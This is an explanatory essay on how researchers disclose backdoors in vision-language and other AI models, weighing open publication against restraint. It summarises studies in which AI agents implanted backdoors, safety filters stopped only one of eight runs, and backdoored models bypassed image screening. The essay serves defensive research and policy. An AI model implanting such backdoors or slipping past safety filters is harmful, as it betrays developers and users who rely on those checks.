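AI is starting to shorten these deadlines. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the company's disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws, and to 45 for all others. According to Zorz's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026), the change takes effect in 2027, and Anthropic made it because AI makes it more likely that other people will find the same flaws. If an attacker is likely to find a flaw within weeks, keeping it secret for three months gives users little protection.

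That reasoning applies differently to a deliberately implanted backdoor, because the attacker already knows the trigger. Users are therefore at risk the whole time the backdoor is kept secret, even if nobody else finds it.

Under OpenAI's plan for fixing software flaws that AI finds, a program's maintainers decide who learns about a flaw first (Zorz, 2026, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*). An open-weight model that thousands of people have copied and altered may have no maintainer who could make that decision for all the copies.

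### Why backdoors don't fit

A new way of poisoning fine-tuning data could affect every developer who uses outside data, so no single company can receive the report and fix the problem for everyone. There may also be no fix, since nobody has a reliable way to remove every kind of backdoor without harming the model. The developer of an open-weight model also can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

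It can also be unclear whether a fix has worked. Correcting the code often removes a software flaw, but a retrained model might still respond to a trigger 3% of the time, or to a slightly different one. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, note that machine-learning models lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states.

Researchers have few precedents to follow. Software flaws normally receive a number in a public catalogue called CVE, so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, identified only two CVE entries for machine-learning systems. When a security company found a way to fool Cylance's AI-based malware detector, CERT published a note about it, but the flaw never received a CVE number.

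Many machine-learning researchers post a new attack online as soon as they have written it up, without telling anyone first. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) predicted that this habit would almost certainly clash with security practice once somebody posted an attack on a widely used product overnight.

Cattell and colleagues proposed a version of coordinated disclosure for AI that covers flaws other than security vulnerabilities. Organisers tried this approach at DEF CON 32, a security conference. Participants received documents describing what a model was supposed to do, then submitted statistical evidence that it did something else, and an independent panel settled disputes. The approach would suit backdoors because a single odd answer proves little. A convincing report would give the rate of the target behaviour with and without the trigger, so the developer could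 repeat the test.

### Whom to tell

| What the researcher has found | Whom to tell first | What they may be able to do before publication |
|---|---|---|
| A new technique | Developers and dataset maintainers who could defend against it | Add checks or change how they collect data |
| A compromised model in public | The site that hosts it, then the developer of the original | Stop downloads and warn people who have copies |
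| A flaw in a closed service | The provider | Withdraw or replace the model for all customers |

Even a general technique may affect people whom the researcher can identify. When Carlini and colleagues warned dataset maintainers about expired domains, most of the maintainers added hash checks. The best reason to delay publication is to give people time to act on a warning in this way.

Researchers who defeat a published defence with a new attack should also tell the people who designed the defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) broke the defences in 13 papers, whose authors were all notified before it was published. Authors from 12 of the papers replied and confirmed that the results were accurate. That work concerned adversarial examples, but notifying designers would also help with backdoor detectors, because the designers could point out if another team had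 run their detector incorrectly.

The host can act fastest against a compromised model on a public site. After JFrog found the password-stealing model, Hugging Face took it offline the same day. A 90-day wait would make little sense here, because people would keep downloading the model.

Researchers should be sure of the evidence before naming anyone in public. A scanner's warning may be a false alarm, and even if the backdoor is real, the person who uploaded the model may not have put it there.

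A public warning can include the compromised file's checksum, which lets people identify exact copies without learning the trigger. Fine-tuned or quantized copies have different checksums, so their owners might need the trigger to test them. But anyone who learns the trigger could use it against copies still in service. One compromise is to publish the checksum immediately, share the trigger privately with the host and known users, and publish the trigger once they have had time to replace the model.

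A flaw in a closed service is closest to an ordinary software flaw, because one company can fix it for everyone. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, the nonprofit Transluce gives developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities it finds in its own evaluations of AI systems. To count as a security vulnerability under the policy, a problem must be reproducible and clearly undesirable, give malicious people meaningful help in causing near-term harm, and have a specific, feasible fix. The policy treats most other problems with a model's behaviour as a separate category.

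A backdoor that makes a closed VLM approve dangerous pictures would probably count as a security vulnerability if the provider could return to an earlier, clean version. A natural backdoor like the birthday cake pattern is harder to classify because it may cause little harm and might take a new training run to remove.

### The case for publishing openly

*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) is one of the clearest statements of this view. Its authors acknowledge that their results could help attackers, but believe that the benefit of letting others develop defences far outweighs the danger. They released all their code and data. Their experiments used public datasets and did not involve live systems or VLMs.

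Publication lets other researchers check whether a defence works and settle disagreements by running rival detectors on the same poisoned data and models. TIJO relied on a public collection of models, and few teams could afford to build such a collection for large VLMs.

Openness may also help defenders more than attackers. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025), which concerns language technology, argues that malicious people will always find time to rebuild an attack from its description, while well-meaning researchers have less time. Withholding code could therefore slow down people working on defences without stopping a determined attacker.

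Users also benefit from a warning. If they know that a vision encoder can carry a backdoor into a finished product, they can choose the encoder's source more carefully, even if no scanner is available. A paper can warn them without including working code by describing what the attacker controlled and how often the attack worked.

### The case for restraint

Researchers cannot undo publication, but they can release withheld material later. Even a backdoored model made for research could end up in someone's product after being copied and renamed a few times.

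Released tools can also let people carry out attacks they couldn't have developed. Bagchi and his co-authors say that *TrojanMaxxing* "lowers the barrier to implanting backdoors in VLMs". It used commercial AI agents and cost less than $30 per run. A novice probably couldn't have done something similar without their materials, though an expert might have.

*NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* also recognises this risk, although it generally favours sharing code. It advises researchers to notify affected parties 60 to 90 days before publication where coordinated disclosure is possible. For open-weight models, they should make their best effort to alert the developer or the hosting platform. If releasing their code would be inappropriate, they should explain why in their paper and consider whether to publish the attack at all.

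Supporters of openness can reply that caution also has drawbacks. Longpre and colleagues reported in 2024 that uncertain rules led some researchers to share sensitive findings only with close contacts. Researchers without the right contacts might never see those findings. The work was also harder to reproduce, and the public learned about problems later.

*TrojanMaxxing* provides some evidence that withholding code may not delay attackers much. Its agents had no internet access, so they couldn't look up existing attacks, yet they produced working backdoors in seven of eight runs. However, they had instructions and tools that the researchers had written for them, and the experiment doesn't show how well a novice would do without those.

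Neither side has measured how much publication helps defenders or attackers. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* says its authors "firmly believe" that their work helps defenders much more than attackers, but they also thought that no deployed system relied on the defences they broke. Researchers who publish a way to backdoor popular VLMs can't assume that deployed systems are unaffected. The argument for openness is strongest for information that defenders can use immediately, and weakest for a ready-made attack tool that no available defence can stop.

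### Partial release

Researchers could describe an attack and its results now and release the code later. The delay only postpones the risk unless somebody can use the time to defend against the attack, for example by adding a check to a dataset or updating a scanner.

Gated release means people must apply before downloading a model or dataset. This lets researchers share backdoored models with others who want to test detectors, while keeping the models away from casual users. An approved user could still leak the files, and somebody has to decide whom to approve. Longpre and colleagues found that researchers had a strong impression that personal connections helped people get into AI companies' access programmes. They suggest that universities or nonprofits could decide whom to admit instead. The same arrangement could work for backdoored test models.

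Choosing harmless target behaviours makes a leaked model less dangerous. Most of the targets in *BackdoorVLM* are harmless stand-ins, such as calling a car a banana. For malicious injection, the models add a sentence announcing that the model has a backdoor, instead of a real advertisement or fraudulent link. That sentence would also alert anyone who came across the backdoor by accident.

The jailbreak models are an exception. The researchers trained them on 200 harmful requests to comply when the trigger was present, so anyone with the models and their triggers could try to get harmful answers. Harmless targets also don't limit what the code can be used for, because an attacker could replace them with dangerous ones.

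Harmless targets can also make tests less realistic. A scanner that looks for a repeated sentence may easily find a model trained to output a sentence saying it has a backdoor, but miss one that changes a single number when reading a scanned invoice. Researchers could test for this by including a few subtle but harmless targets, such as describing a blue cup as green.

Publishing a defence with the attack gives users a way to respond. *TrojanMaxxing* includes an AI agent's audit of the edited weights and a test of quantization, which some researchers use to weaken backdoors.

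Compressing a model through quantization did not reliably remove its backdoor. One edited copy of ShieldGemma 2, a model that screens images, approved every triggered picture at both reduced precisions and still behaved normally on almost all clean ones. In most of the other edited models, quantization stopped the attacker's exact output but also badly damaged ordinary performance. One PaliGemma backdoor still worked 96% of the time at the lower precision, and disappeared at the higher one only when the model's clean answers had also changed. The researchers used 50 examples per model, so small differences mean little.

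Publishing a defence in the same paper as an attack doesn't automatically make the release safe. Anyone who relies on the defence would need to be able to run it, and attackers can study it and change their method.

### What recent papers did

| Work | What the authors released or promised | What they wrote about misuse | Prior notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BackdoorVLM*, 2025 version | All code, backdoored models and training data | No ethics statement in the main text | None mentioned |
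| *TrojanMaxxing* | Their materials, including the agent's full instructions | No ethics statement | None mentioned |
| *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* | All code and data | The benefits outweigh the risk | No live systems involved |
| *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* | The attack methods, with attack examples offered to the authors of the defences | The benefits outweigh the risk | Authors of all 13 defences |
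| Microsoft's scanner | A detection method and its known limits | Misuse not discussed | None mentioned |

*BackdoorVLM* is meant to make attacks and defences easier to compare, and releasing test models serves that purpose. The 2025 version offered defenders little else, but the version published at the ACM Multimedia conference in 2026 has "attacks and defenses" in its title.

*TrojanMaxxing* used Anthropic's models to edit five VLMs, and Anthropic's safety filters stopped only one of the eight runs. Anthropic was an obvious company to notify before publication, because it could have used the notice to improve its filters. The developers of the five VLMs had less to gain, because the attack doesn't depend on a mistake in their models. When a paper doesn't mention prior notice, readers can't tell whether the researchers gave any.

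Microsoft published a way to find backdoors in text models rather than a new way to implant them, and gave an email address for people who suspect they have a poisoned model. Attackers can still learn from the method which signs to avoid. But defenders can't use or check a secret scanner. They are also less likely to trust a clean result too much if the scanner's limits are published.

Conferences can influence these choices by asking authors to discuss the consequences of their work. *FLARE-AI*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, includes an impact statement that covers how someone could misuse its reporting system. Such a statement shows the authors' reasoning, but it can't undo the release of a paper and code already posted online. Impact statements would be more informative if authors of attack papers also had to state whom they notified, when, and what they withheld.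 *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* already recommends recording most of this in the paper.

### Legal protection for people who test closed models

A researcher looking for a backdoor in a closed VLM might send thousands of altered pictures, or try to make the model approve something it should refuse. This could look like an attack to the provider. Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that leading AI companies' terms of service prohibited much of the research that had exposed flaws in their models. Researchers had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing public-interest work.

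Several companies had safe harbours, which are promises not to punish researchers who follow certain rules, but these mainly covered traditional security flaws such as unauthorised access to accounts. Meta and Anthropic also kept the sole right to decide whether someone had acted in good faith. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the paper.

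Longpre and colleagues propose two commitments for companies. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue good-faith researchers who follow its disclosure policy, including under US laws against computer intrusion and bypassing copyright protection. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to suspend their accounts, and would offer independent review of applications and an appeals process. Researchers would have to report flaws promptly, protect other people's data and keep the details confidential for an agreed period.

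Attackers could pretend to be researchers to claim the protection. The proposal deals with this partly by judging people by what they did rather than who they say they are. Somebody who used a backdoor to get past a customer's safety filter would lose the protection. The promise would also cover only civil claims by the company, since a company can't grant immunity from criminal law.

Companies' policies have since become more detailed, but coverage is uneven. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. Of these companies, 36% had no public way to report a vulnerability, and only 18% mentioned AI-specific problems. Of the policies that did, 67% included a safe harbour, compared with 18% of the others.

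Their list of vulnerabilities has no separate entry for backdoors. The nearest categories are data poisoning, which six policies accepted and one excluded, and supply-chain flaws, which four accepted and one excluded. Two companies rejected some AI reports because they could not patch the problem, and five because the problem was hard to reproduce. A researcher who knows a backdoor's trigger can easily show how to reproduce the problem. Rejecting problems that can't be patched is more serious, because a company might reject a report about a backdoor when it doesn't know how to remove the backdoor.

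Further attempts to protect researchers in 2026 did not create a general right to test models. In January, HackerOne, a company that runs vulnerability reporting programmes, introduced a voluntary framework meant to give AI researchers legal clarity. Johnson (2026) reports in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that it covers people who study safety and unexpected behaviour as well as security.

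US state legislators have mostly not addressed the issue. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten bills on advanced AI and found that none had a safe harbour for security research done with AI. The bills regulate developers, not researchers, but they can still affect research. For example, a Michigan bill requires large developers to plan for model-assisted cyberattacks. A developer that responded with strict filters could also block people from using its model to inspect suspicious weights.

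Researchers who study downloaded weights don't risk losing an account with the provider, which is one reason much of this research uses open-weight models. They can publish a finding without the provider's permission, but they may have more trouble working out who needs to know.

### Where to send a report

Model-sharing sites are the natural place to report a compromised open-weight model. Piao and colleagues include Hugging Face among nine companies that actively encourage reports about AI vulnerabilities. Hugging Face's list of eligible problems is explicitly not exhaustive, so new kinds of backdoor may qualify. Other companies that host or build models may be harder to contact, since 68% of data science and machine-learning platforms had no reporting channel.

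A researcher who finds a fault in a widely used image encoder may need to contact many organisations at once. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found that each collected different information. OpenAI's security form had seven fields, while a form run by MITRE, a US nonprofit, had 53. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. The researchers also found little evidence that AI companies passed reports on to competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

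They built FLARE-AI to reduce this work, after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations. The person reporting a flaw states whether it has already caused harm and whether someone could exploit it deliberately, then sees only the questions that apply. A report needs as few as six answers. FLARE-AI turns the answers into a standard file, suggests recipients and can send the file to several developers, coordinators and databases at once. It doesn't store reports centrally by default, because a collection of unfixed flaws would be valuable to attackers.

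FLARE-AI accepts reports of every kind of flaw, including those that involve no malicious intent, so a natural backdoor would qualify. This scope follows the broad definition of AI flaws that Longpre and others proposed in 2025. CERT, MITRE and Hugging Face helped design FLARE-AI, and several of the organisations involved agreed to receive reports through it. The researchers have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes.

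FLARE-AI's main gap for backdoors is that it does not yet address supply-chain flaws, which spread from one model to another through fine-tuning or shared training data. When someone reports a poisoned encoder, FLARE-AI can notify the developers the reporter names, but the reporter may have no way of knowing which closed products contain the encoder.
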